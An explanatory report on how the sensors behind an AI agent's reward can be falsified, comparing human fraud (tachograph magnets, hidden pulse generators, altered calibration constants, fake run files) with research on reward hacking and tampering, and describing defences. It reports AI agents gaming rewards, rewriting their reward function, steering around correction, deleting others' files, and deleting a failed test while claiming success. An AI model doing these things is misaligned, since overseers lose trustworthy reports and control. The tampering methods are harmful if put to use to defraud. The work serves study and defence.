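# Detecting physical tampering with the sensors that feed an AI system's reward signal

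## Where a reading can be falsified between the event and the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. A training process gives the agent a number, the reward signal, for what it does. Over many rounds, the process adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned high numbers becomes more frequent. In a video game, the number can come straight from the score. When an agent moves things in the physical world, computing the reward requires instruments such as a camera, a scale, a counter or a satellite receiver. Any instrument whose reading helps to compute the reward signal is a reward sensor. An agent that finds a way to make a reward sensor read falsely can collect the reward without doing the task.

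People have faked sensor readings for decades. Insurers use these readings to set prices and hand out vouchers, road-transport regulators use them to fine drivers, and game companies use them to rank players. All of them have encountered faked readings and built defences. Their experience matters here because it comes from real instruments, whereas most of the evidence on AI agents comes from simulated sensors and software tests.

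### A robot paid by the parcel

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it puts on a shelf. A camera above the shelf reads the parcel's label, a scale under the shelf measures the added weight, and a program awards the point if the label and weight match the stock list. In one shift the robot shelves 80 parcels, but the camera and scale record 100.

The observed reward is the reward computed from the readings, here 100. The true reward is the one the designers would give if they saw what really happened, here 80. If *e* stands for the events of the shift, *s* for the readings and *f* for the scoring program, the observed reward is *f(s)* and the true reward is some *g(e)* that no instrument measures directly. The designers use *f(s)* because it matches *g(e)* when the readings haven't been falsified. Training uses only *f(s)*, so it strengthens whatever the robot did to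 get the extra 20 points along with whatever it did to earn the other 80.

Sensor tampering means making a reading false by acting on the sensor, its surroundings or its data. It is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high observed reward while failing at the intended task. A robot can also hack its reward when every reading is true. For example, if the reward rule does not check which shelf a parcel belongs on, the robot can pile everything on the nearest one, and the camera and scale will correctly show that the parcels are on a shelf. The designers would have to rewrite the rule, because better sensors would not help. Tampering can earn a reward even when the rule is sound, because it makes the rule's input false.

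Six links lie between the parcel and the point, and the reading can go wrong at any of them.

| Link | What happens in the warehouse | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical event | The robot puts a parcel on the shelf | The robot shelves an empty carton with a brick in it and a copied label |
| Sensor | The camera and the scale register the parcel | A damaged scale sticks at a high value |
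| Signal line | A cable carries the readings to a computer | A second device on the cable sends readings of its own |
| Stored data | A log keeps one entry per parcel | The log gains an entry for a parcel that never existed |
| Scoring rule | A program turns entries into points | Someone widens the weight tolerance until an empty carton passes |
| Payout | The training process credits the points to this robot | The robot receives points for another robot's parcels |

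### Who pays on a reading, and for what

Motor insurers rely on telematics, in which a phone, plug-in device or built-in unit records how someone drives and sends the data to an insurer or operator. Qi, Woolway and colleagues (2025), in *Telematics in Insurance*, describe three models. Pay-as-you-drive bases the premium mainly on distance, pay-how-you-drive bases it on driving style, and manage-how-you-drive adds alerts and coaching during the journey. The usual measurements are speed, harsh braking and acceleration, cornering force, time of day and distance. Insurers use them to set prices and to decide on renewals and cancellations.

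Insurers measure driving with either a box in the car or the driver's own phone. Phones cost less and customers prefer them, so they have spread quickly. *Smartphone Placement within Vehicles* (Wahlström, Skog and colleagues, 2019) puts their share of insurance telematics at 29% in March 2018, up from 2% two years earlier. But a phone is not attached to the vehicle, so the software has to infer whether it is on a seat, in a pocket or out of the car altogether.

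Madden's *Telematics in Auto Insurance*, a set of slides for American insurance regulators from the telematics company CMT, describes how phone data leads to discounts and rewards for drivers. The phone supplies accelerometer, gyroscope and satellite-positioning data. Software corrects the data for time and the phone's orientation, identifies risky events such as hard braking, and matches the trip to a map. The resulting score is used to set a discount or reward. Drivers with the South African insurer Discovery Insure, for example, earn points towards fuel vouchers and Uber rides. A driver who cheats gets a cheaper policy or free fuel, and the insurer underprices the risk.

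Health insurers and public health agencies reward exercise in a similar way. In Britain, the insurer Vitality's *Fitness tracker offers* page lists 3 points for 7,000 steps in a day, 5 for 10,000 and 8 for 12,500, and Vitality accepts steps from any eligible device. In Singapore's public scheme, described in the Health Promotion Board's *National Steps Challenge Terms and Conditions*, participants earn 10 points from 5,000 steps, 25 from 7,500 and 40 from 10,000, and exchange them for vouchers. The bands matter to a cheat because most false steps add no points and a few add many. In the Singapore scheme, going from 5,000 steps to 7,499 adds no points, but the next step adds 15.

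In road transport, the authorities mostly punish tampering. A tachograph records speed, driving time and rest in lorries and coaches so that inspectors can enforce the limits on working hours. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes the digital version as a vehicle unit with a printer, a display and two card slots, connected to the gearbox through a secured sensor. Each driver inserts a personal smart card, and the unit stores about twelve months of driving and duty periods.

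Here a true reading works against the driver, so the cheat hides an event rather than inventing one, as the step-counter cheat does. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be tampering with a sensor that deducts points for dropped parcels. The driver gains extra hours on the road. Sherrington (2010), in *Fiddler on the hoof*, quotes a haulage association's head of training, who says that some employers want jobs to be more profitable, while some drivers are afraid of losing work or want to get home without an overnight stop. According to Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification*, the British enforcement agency often suspects the bosses before the drivers, because the more advanced devices are hard to install and tend to turn up across whole fleets.

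Tachograph tampering is not rare, though clean figures are hard to find. In a campaign of roadside checks, Spain's traffic authority, the DGT (2026), reported 2,961 drivers for breaking the rules on driving and rest times, and made another 257 reports over tachographs. Those 257 cover incorrect use as well as fraud and manipulation, so the number of deliberate cases is smaller by an unknown amount.

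Online games differ from the other cases because the reward is usually rank. A console measures the player's hand movements through a controller, and the game turns them into aim, shots and wins. Anti-cheat is the software, hardware checks and review that detect cheating in games and virtual sport. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026), from the publisher of a large shooting game, says that a player who loses to a cheater in ranked mode loses Skill Rating as well as the match. On exercise-tracking services such as Strava, where runners and cyclists post their routes, the rewards are similar, namely leaderboard places and the regard of friends.

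### The human cases, link by link

The easiest place to cheat is the event itself. *Fitbit Users Are Finding Creative Ways to Cheat* (Wieczner, 2016) cites a Wall Street Journal account of people who fixed step counters to dogs, hamster wheels, power tools and ceiling fans to win office fitness competitions. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day, which in Singapore would earn the top band every day of the year. The insurer Discovery's *Enjoying rewards you didn't earn?* mentions members who lay in bed waving an arm until the counter reached 10,000, who put the tracker on a child at a trampoline park, and who swiped in and out of the gym for the points. None of this required technical knowledge, and none of the devices malfunctioned; the step counters registered rhythmic movement that really occurred.

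These are staged inputs, meaning false physical events shown to working, untouched sensors. Telematics is also open to them. Insurance Times describes how a customer could commit fraud by putting the phone in a more cautious relative's car, or by recording a bus journey and passing it off as driving, but gives no count of how often either has happened. Leaving the phone at home is simpler. The trip then produces no reading, which benefits the customer where readings can only raise the price. CMT sells a small windscreen tag for its phone system, and Madden lists among its advantages that it records driving events even when the phone is absent.

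A magnet is the classic way to falsify a reading at the sensor. The motion sensor on a lorry's gearbox generates pulses as the gears turn, and a strong magnet beside it can stop it responding. Trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* describes how officers of Spain's Guardia Civil stopped a lorry they had just seen driving, found its tachograph recording rest, and then found a magnet. The evidence that the magnet caused the false reading is about as strong as any in this field, because an authorised workshop tested the lorry with and without it. The tachograph kept recording rest as the lorry moved with the magnet in place, and worked normally once it was removed.

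The method was already in use in the first quarter of 2010, when, Commercial Motor reported, a British police group found magnets on 30% of the foreign lorries it checked. The checks were targeted, so that figure does not represent foreign lorries in general. Sherrington quotes the director of a tachograph company as saying that a magnet also knocks out the speed limiter and can disable the speedometer, effects its user may not want.

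Further along the signal path, another source can supply the pulses even when the sensor works perfectly. European Union law treats this stretch separately, defining the vehicle unit as the tachograph without the motion sensor and its connecting cables (European Union, 2024). In *TISPOL warns of evolving Technology for tachograph fraud*, AndrewT (2016) relays a warning from the European traffic police network about a Lithuanian vehicle with a hidden second pulse generator that the driver could operate by remote control. Police found manipulations in four vehicles from the same company within seven weeks.

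Trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes a concealed switch wired to the tachograph of a lorry first registered less than two weeks earlier. During a test drive with the switch on, the tachograph recorded rest and a speed of 0 km/h. Anti-lock brakes, stability control and adaptive cruise control switched off because they too depended on the lorry's motion data. The driver and the company denied the allegations. In France, according to Trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*, a driver admitted using a remote control to interfere with the record. The missing 333 km were a little more than half the journey.

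Game cheats work at the same link, with a small adapter between the player's hands and the console. Windows Central's *Activision takes a stand against XIM cheating in Call of Duty* explains that the adapter lets a player use a mouse and keyboard while the console registers a controller. Controller players get aim assist, which nudges their aim towards the target because thumbsticks are imprecise. HotHardware's *The End Of XIM?* points out that the adapter emulates an official controller, so aim assist stays on for someone who already has the precision of a mouse. Some adapters also cancel a gun's recoil automatically. In telematics the link is by radio, and the known trick is to block it. Insurance Times mentions devices that do this between the box and the data centre, so that the vehicle disappears from the insurer's records.

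Stored data can be forged without any event or sensor. Arthur Bouffard, a Dutch-based developer, noticed that he could edit the files in which running apps keep position, heart rate and pace. He built a website where users draw a route and download a file of a fake run, ready to upload to Strava. *Fake My Run is exactly what it sounds like* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) gives Bouffard's count of more than 200,000 visitors and about 500 buyers, with prices starting at 42 US cents a file. He meant the site as satire, but Strava deleted activities and banned accounts. Friends asked about one of his test runs almost at once, but that run was in Antarctica, and a more plausible forgery might have gone unnoticed.

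The scoring rule is the least obvious target. Before a tachograph can judge anything it has to turn pulses into speed, and for that it stores a calibration constant, the number of pulses the vehicle produces per kilometre. Speed is then

speed in km/h = pulses per second × 3,600 ÷ pulses per kilometre.

A lorry whose sensor produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre generates 200 pulses a second at 90 km/h. If someone changes the stored pulses-per-kilometre constant to 9,000, the same 200 pulses are read as 80 km/h. The sensor, cable and arithmetic all work correctly, but the speed is wrong for as long as the altered constant stays in memory. Spanish police suspect similar tampering in Pontevedra. VigoÉ reports that the Guardia Civil is investigating ten people over altered calibration parameters that falsified lorries' speed data and affected the speed limiter. The inquiry began in June 2023 with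 a single vehicle.

Even when every measurement is right, the payout can credit the wrong person. The Star describes runners hiring "Strava mules" to run for them. The Singapore scheme reserves the right to claw back rewards from participants who use other people's profiles, and the Health Promotion Board may refer them to the police. Lorry drivers borrow colleagues' cards to keep driving after they have used up the day's hours. The tachograph then records the driving accurately but attributes it to the colleague.

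### Staged inputs, attacks on the device and attacks on the data

These cases fall into three kinds, based on what the cheat interferes with. A staged input changes what is in front of the equipment but leaves the equipment itself alone. An attack on the device interferes with the sensor, its wiring or the surrounding hardware. An attack on the data alters a run, log entry or calibration constant that the system has stored.

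European enforcement practice already separates some of these cases. The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS, 2023), prepared for the European Commission, has an infringement table with separate entries for using a fraudulent device that can modify the tachograph's records, falsifying or destroying the data, and driving with someone else's card. All three carry the highest grade of seriousness.

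A useful test for telling a staged input from an attack on the device is whether the sensor still correctly measures whatever is in front of it. The step counter on the dog correctly counts the dog's steps, so the input is staged. The magnet makes the tachograph's gearbox sensor measure incorrectly, so it is an attack on the device, even though it acts on the sensor's surroundings and leaves the tachograph closed and uncut. A borrowed driver card is a staged input because the slot correctly reads a genuine card that belongs to someone other than the driver, even though the false result appears at the payout. The phone in the careful relative's car is also a staged input.

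Where a reading is falsified matters because each defence stops only some kinds of tampering. A seal on the gearbox sensor makes it harder to open or swap the sensor without leaving a trace, and a cryptographic signature can show that a reading came from a particular sensor and arrived unaltered. Neither would have stopped the arm-waving Discovery member, whose tracker was genuine and whose data arrived intact. An insurer that learned to tell a dog's gait from a person's could still accept a convincing fake file from someone who hadn't walked at all.

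The three kinds also require different things of the cheat. Staging requires some nerve and perhaps the use of a pet. A hidden pulse generator requires parts, a skilled installer and time alone with the vehicle. For a forged file, somebody has to write the program once, but each further copy takes almost no effort, and the five hundred people who paid Bouffard did not need to understand file formats.

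What the warehouse robot can falsify depends on what it can reach. A robot with an arm and no network access can stage parcels, lean on the scale or knock the camera askew. If its designers also let it write to the stock database, perhaps to correct labelling errors, it can change the log and the listed weights and so raise its score without touching a parcel. A training process that rewards the result could lead the robot to do any of this without a human-like motive.

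A cheat also needs only one unprotected point between the event and the reward. A tachograph, which records a driver's driving and rest times, can be made to show falsely that the driver was resting in several ways. Police have found a magnet at the sensor and a switch wired to the recorder, and a driver can hide the same hours by using a colleague's card. Europe replaced paper tachograph discs with digital units partly to make fraud harder, but the European Union soon described a "new threat" from devices installed to defraud the new system.

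## Why learning agents tamper with the sensors that reward them

A learning agent can end up tampering with a sensor without knowing what the tampering does, unlike a lorry driver who puts a magnet on a gearbox sensor. This can happen because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reading.

### How training strengthens an accident

Suppose the warehouse robot starts out clumsy. In 79 of 100 attempts, it drops the parcel and earns nothing. In 20, it shelves the parcel and earns one point. In the remaining attempt, it fumbles the parcel across the scale and past the camera twice, and the parcel ends up on the floor. The program counts two parcels, so the robot earns two points.

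Suppose also that each round of training triples a behaviour's share once for each point it earned, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Before rescaling, a two-point behaviour's share grows ninefold, while a zero-point behaviour's share stays the same.

| Round | Parcel dropped | Parcel shelved | Parcel counted twice | Observed reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.22 |
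| 1 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 23% | 53% | 24% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 6% | 40% | 54% | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 79% | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 1.92 |

For two rounds the training looks like a success, since the robot shelves more than twice as many parcels as it did at the start. Then double counting replaces actual shelving, even though the observed reward rises in every round.

The tripling rule simplifies one that *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies to robots with camera-based rewards. A common form of training penalises the agent for straying from its starting behaviour. The best policy under that penalty weights each behaviour's starting probability by the exponential of its reward. A behaviour therefore spreads if it earns more than the behaviours it can replace. Tampering can spread even if it earns no more than success, as long as it earns more than dropping the parcel.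 If the double count had earned only one point, it would have spread exactly as fast as honest shelving.

Reward can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, so an agent must first tamper by chance. In one simulated task from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a robot could tamper with its reward by holding a button. Robots trained with a standard algorithm consistently discovered this once a goal happened to lie in the button's area.

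### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Unlike the clumsy robot, which plans nothing, more capable agents can predict the effects of their actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out when such an agent has a reason to tamper. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns readings into reward, from tampering with that function's inputs. Widening the weight tolerance on the warehouse's parcel check would be tampering with the function. An agent can also falsify the inputs without changing the program, for instance by holding a picture in front of the camera. Most sensor tampering is of this second kind.

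A causal influence diagram can show whether an agent might have a reason to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can gain reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the intended chain, the robot's action moves a parcel and the parcel's position produces the reward. If the robot can also alter the scoring program, a second chain runs from the action through the program to the reward, bypassing the parcel. Without this second chain, the agent has no reason to tamper with the program. Even with it, the agent may have no reason to tamper, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward everywhere has nothing to gain.

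Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds only. The observed reward is

reward = *a* × diamonds in the goal area + *b* × rocks in the goal area,

with intended values of *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Two tiles on the grid represent *a* and *b*, and each value flips between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on its tile. The agent with the highest observed reward sets both to 1 and then collects everything.

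A language model has done something comparable in software. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a model trained on a series of tasks that offered opportunities to cheat, starting with political flattery. The model then got access to a version of its own code and rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, without being trained to do so. A model without the earlier training made no such attempt in 100,000 trials. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for its plans, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

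Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy for reward-function tampering that Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed. Before acting, the agent simulates where each plan would lead and scores the outcome with its current reward function. An ordinary agent planning at time *k* maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times *t*, where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. The altered agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), with the settings fixed at their present values. If rocks count as −1 now, a plan to flip the tile and gather rocks scores badly, because the agent scores the rocks with their current value, not the flipped one.

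As a side effect, this can lead the agent to avoid correction. In the grid, the starting function wrongly rewards rocks, and the agent gets a corrected function if it walks past the user. One version of the agent takes into account that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, so it steers around the user to keep its current function. Another version plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, and it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

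None of this protects a camera, because a current reward function that counts diamonds in an image will also count a picture of a diamond, now and later. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to the lens. It earns the most by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have reached its destination, and stops driving.

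Proposed defenses against input tampering compute the reward from more than the latest reading. A history-based reward uses the whole record of actions and observations, so it can in principle withhold reward from an agent that visited the taping tile. A belief-based reward uses the agent's own internal estimate of the state of the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens still needs to predict what it will see once the picture comes off, so it has reason to keep track of the real diamonds. This approach can fail if the agent reaches beliefs that the reward function misinterprets, or if the observations never reveal whether the task is done.

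The analysis implies that an agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to leave the camera alone, because falsifying the picture would also deprive the agent of useful information. In the warehouse, however, a robot that steers by its own camera loses nothing by falsifying the picture from the camera above the shelf.

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would hold against ever more capable agents, so they look for designs that remove the reason to tamper. However, their arguments are about causal diagrams, and they leave practical algorithms and experiments for later. Their designs also require an agent that scores its plans before acting, whereas the plain trial-and-error learning in the table adjusts behaviour to whatever reward the agent receives after acting.

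### REALab puts the reward within the agent's reach

Ordinary simulators can't show this kind of tampering because the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers the reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel and stores the reward in a pair of blocks in a simulated 3D world. The agent's reward is the difference between the blocks' positions along one axis, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the reading temporarily, while moving the other, the base block, also shifts every later reading.

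The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and a large one worth 10, which was behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. An agent trained in the standard way, on the reward the blocks showed, ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off, because moving a block changed the reward reading far more than collecting any apple could.

Two other agents had the same opportunity to tamper. One learned by imitating a demonstrator, whose recommended actions also reached it through blocks. It gathered apples, left the blocks alone and scored somewhat below the demonstrator. The other chose each action to maximise an adviser's rating of that single action. It also mostly gathered apples, but when its route took it right beside a block, it picked the block up and carried it around. These observations come from one simple simulated task and don't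 include measured rates, but they show that how an agent learns from its feedback can matter as much as how well the feedback is protected.

Kumar and colleagues note that real robots often work in an area physically isolated from the machines that calculate their rewards, which keeps the scoring program out of reach. A reward sensor can't always be placed that far away, because the scale has to sit under the shelf that the arm is loading. Kumar and colleagues expect more tampering where the feedback mechanism uses things the agent must handle anyway. They also expect more where a single high-level command sets off a long sequence of movements, because the agent then needs fewer lucky choices to discover how to tamper.

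### From a simulated gripper to a real arm

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, includes the original team's account of the best-known case, which dates from 2017. The team wanted a simulated claw to grasp objects but had no formula for a good grasp. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and the training process inferred a reward from their choices. The viewers saw the scene from a single angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues to help the viewers judge depth.

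The gripper is a case of staged input, like the step counter on the dog. The simulated camera recorded exactly what was in front of it, but people misjudged the distance because the picture was flat.

A more recent case involves video world models, AI systems that generate video predictions of what will happen when a robot acts. Developers can train them by rewarding clips that a second AI model scores highly. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports clips that earned high scores while blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical defects. One obstructed clip scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Other clips avoided errors by barely moving or by simplifying the background. During training, the scores mostly stayed within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. Li and colleagues responded with a reward that gives zero to a clip whose essential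 content cannot be verified. No camera is involved here, since the model generates the obstruction along with the rest of the picture. The clips are evidence that a reward can favour hiding a failure, but not that a robot would learn to cover a lens.

There appears to be no documented case of a robot or industrial machine learning, outside simulation, to falsify the readings of the physical sensor behind its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task, but as a generic example, without citing an incident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presents a thought experiment in which a cleaning robot pours bleach down the drain because its reward depends on how much bleach it uses.

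The evidence from real hardware mostly concerns AI models that misjudge accurate images. In *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), a Google robotics model gave a real robot 5 out of 5 for putting down a toy monkey, although the footage showed the robot holding it above a towel. If such scores are the only reward, the robot learns from the errors. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks this way, in four simulators and on one real tabletop. The robots reached a 50% success rate on only 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, both 2025 models. The failures were mainly reward hacking. With the researchers' purpose-built model as the judge, robots reached that rate on 24 tasks.

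Luo and colleagues come closest to a physical demonstration. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, an AI model that uses eight frames of video to estimate the chance that the robot succeeded. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. The usual checks did not reveal this. Robometer scored a success higher than a failure of any kind about 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

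They then ran the trained policies, the learned rules that turn camera images into movements, on a real robot arm. All the training had taken place in simulation. Before it, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. That rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and to 10.0% after the same training on the simulator's own record of what had happened. Each figure comes from 120 trials, and the 14-point gap between the two training methods could plausibly be as small as 4 or as large as 25. This was reward hacking on a physical robot, but it involved no sensor tampering, because the wrong drawer really did open and the camera showed it opening.

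Physical tampering may be rare, but Schroeder and colleagues observe that reward-based training on real robots has so far needed a lot of engineering for each task, so few robots have had much opportunity to tamper. A robot that tampered successfully would also appear as a success in its own training log.

### How often frontier agents cheat in software

There is far more evidence on software agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which covers the results, adds figures of 4.1%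 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest of these rates is nearly eighty times the lowest, so something in how developers build and train the models must make a large difference. Cheating on this scale is therefore avoidable in agents that learn from rewards.

Gray Swan counts more than falsified measurements as cheating. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), its test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and a sensor measuring free space would still have given a correct reading.

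Rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents built on six frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Rates look lower in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

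These figures are a poor guide to physical sensors. A software agent can reach a test file with one command, whereas a robot has to move an arm to the scale, and some robots can't reach it at all. But holding a parcel at a misleading angle may leave no trace, while deleting a file tends to leave one in a log. The tests also measure models that have finished training. The robot in the table double-counted parcels in only 1% of attempts at the start, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, and reached 92% because training continued on the false readings.

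### How an agent differs from a human cheat

A learning agent gets far more practice than a person. Each of Luo and colleagues' simulated training runs consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 tries at one drawer. A haulier would need years to test 5,040 ways of placing a magnet. An accident that happens once in a thousand tries turns up about five times in a run of that length, and training can build on it.

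A failed attempt in simulation takes only a little computing time. Real hardware is slower and wears out, which may be why Schroeder and colleagues repeated their simulated experiments three times but ran the real ones once. So learning agents are likely to find most of their tricks in simulation, and those tricks can carry over to the real machine, as the wrong-drawer trick did.

The risk of a fine or prosecution deters some people from tampering. An agent's nearest equivalent is a lower reward, which it receives only if someone detects the tampering and feeds the finding back into training. Telling an agent that a trick is unacceptable may not stop it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Tricks also spread easily among machines because an operator can copy one trained policy to a whole fleet.

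An agent's tendencies come partly from the sensor readings that reward it, so each falsified reward makes the next falsification more likely. A driver's wish to get home, by contrast, exists before the tachograph is installed, and a false reading doesn't change it. Because rewards shape the agent, designers can return to a saved copy, change the reward and train it again, which an insurer can't do with a policyholder. When Luo and colleagues did this with a reward that ignored movements of the wrong drawer, the real arm opened that drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

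## Seals, device authentication and signed records

The most direct defence against sensor tampering is to make the sensor hard to alter and its readings hard to forge. The European tachograph is a useful example because its motion sensor needs a security certificate before the authorities will approve it, and the certification documents match each security feature to the attack it is meant to counter.

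### The seal, the casing and the magnet

The European Commission's *Digital Tachograph* (2017) lists ten threats that a certified motion sensor must withstand. They range from disconnecting the sensor from the gearbox to stealing its cryptographic keys in transit. The threat model includes highly capable attackers.

An approved workshop fits the sensor to the gearbox and seals the joint. The seal can show an inspector that someone has taken the sensor out, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Lesikar (2019), the Czech manufacturer of the TACH3 sensor, says nobody can break or remove the seal and reattach it without leaving detectable signs.

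The rules for the casing follow the same reasoning. If the casing can open, the sensor must detect any opening, even during six months without external power, and notify the recorder. If it can't, any attempt to force it must leave marks that are easy to see. Lesikar chose a casing that doesn't open, so its sensor sends no alarm when someone forces the casing, and only an inspection will reveal the damage.

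Magnets needed a different countermeasure because they leave no mark. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009), since repealed, manufacturers could either use a sensing element that was immune to or shielded from magnetic fields, or use a sensor that reacted to a disturbing field so that the recorder stored a fault. The rule applied from October 2012 but did not make owners replace working tachographs, so older lorries could keep sensors that a magnet would disable. The 2017 requirements offer the same two options.

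Lesikar's sensors use two sensing elements. *Certification Report Lesikar TACH 2* (2016), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes this design in the previous model. Both elements detect the passing teeth of a wheel in the gearbox, and at least one should keep working in any external magnetic field. The evaluators applied a 300-millitesla magnet, about as strong as a good permanent magnet at its surface. They also lowered the supply voltage, flooded the data line with messages and measured the sensor's power consumption for traces of its keys. They found no vulnerabilities. That result covers one model and the attacks known in 2016, and CSEC recommends regular reassessment because attack methods change.

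### Pairing the sensor with the recorder

However good the sensor is, its pulses travel down a cable, where a hidden generator could replace them. To prevent this, a workshop pairs the sensor with the recorder, the vehicle unit in the cab. Lesikar describes the exchange between the two devices:

1. The recorder requests the sensor's serial number, and the sensor sends it unencrypted.
2. The recorder encrypts the serial number and sends it back. The sensor compares the result with an encrypted copy that the factory put in its memory. Only a recorder with the right key can produce a match.
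3. The sensor sends its own pairing key, encrypted with the system's master key. The recorder decrypts the pairing key and uses it to send the sensor a new session key.
4. The recorder sends data about the pairing, including the date and the recorder's serial number. The sensor returns the data encrypted with the session key, and if the recorder recovers what it sent, it accepts the sensor as genuine.

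The recorder can't do this alone, because it holds only one share of the master key. The other share is on a smart card that the authorities issue to workshops:

master key = recorder's share ⊕ workshop card's share.

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Neither share alone reveals anything about the master key, and no part of the system stores the whole key. A driver who buys a spare sensor therefore can't pair it without a workshop card.

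After pairing, the sensor sends unprotected speed pulses in real time along one wire and encrypted messages along another. The messages include a counter that drops by one with every pulse. From time to time, the recorder compares the pulses it has received with the change in the counter. The lorry in the earlier example has a sensor that produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre. If a hidden switch cuts the pulse wire for one kilometre, the counter drops by 8,000 while the recorder receives no pulses, and the mismatch exposes the switch. Playing back an old message wouldn't help the driver, because the recorder sends a new random number each time and the sensor's reply must include it.

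| Attack | Feature that answers it | When the tampering shows |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet beside the sensor | Two sensing elements | The reading should stay correct |
| Spare sensor in place of the real one | Pairing keys and the workshop card | When the pairing fails |
| False pulses on the cable | Encrypted pulse counter | At the next comparison |
| Replay of old messages | New random number in each exchange | At once |
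| Changes to the sensor's software or stored data | Checksums at start-up and during operation | At the next self-test |
| Forcing the casing | Casing that does not open | When somebody looks |
| Disconnecting the sensor from the gearbox | Seal, workshop inspections and roadside checks | When somebody looks |

Cryptography does not protect against the last attack in the table, in which someone unscrews the sensor and turns a toothed wheel in front of it. The sensor correctly counts the teeth, encrypts the count and sends it to a recorder, which accepts it. Lesikar counters this attack mainly with measures outside the sensor, namely the seal and the people who inspect it.

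The system also relies on honest workshops. The European Commission assumes in its requirements that the authorities approve workshops and check them regularly. A false calibration constant entered with a genuine workshop card would pass every check in the table.

Laboratory results are also weak evidence of how often the system fails on the road. The German lorry with the concealed switch was almost new, so it should have had a certified sensor, yet its tachograph recorded rest while the lorry was moving. Certification covers the sensor and the recorder as the manufacturer delivers them, but a cheat can tamper with any part of the installation.

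After 20 failed authentication attempts or a failed self-test, Lesikar's sensor stores an error and stops sending protected data, but it continues to send plain pulses. This makes sense in a moving lorry, whose driver needs a speed display. It would be wrong for an AI reward, because a training process can discard unprotected readings.

### Checking a player's computer from outside

Game companies have a harder problem, because the cheater owns the computer and can change almost anything on it, including the software that checks for cheating. Call of Duty's makers warn that cheat software can make checks on the player's own machine falsely report "all clear".

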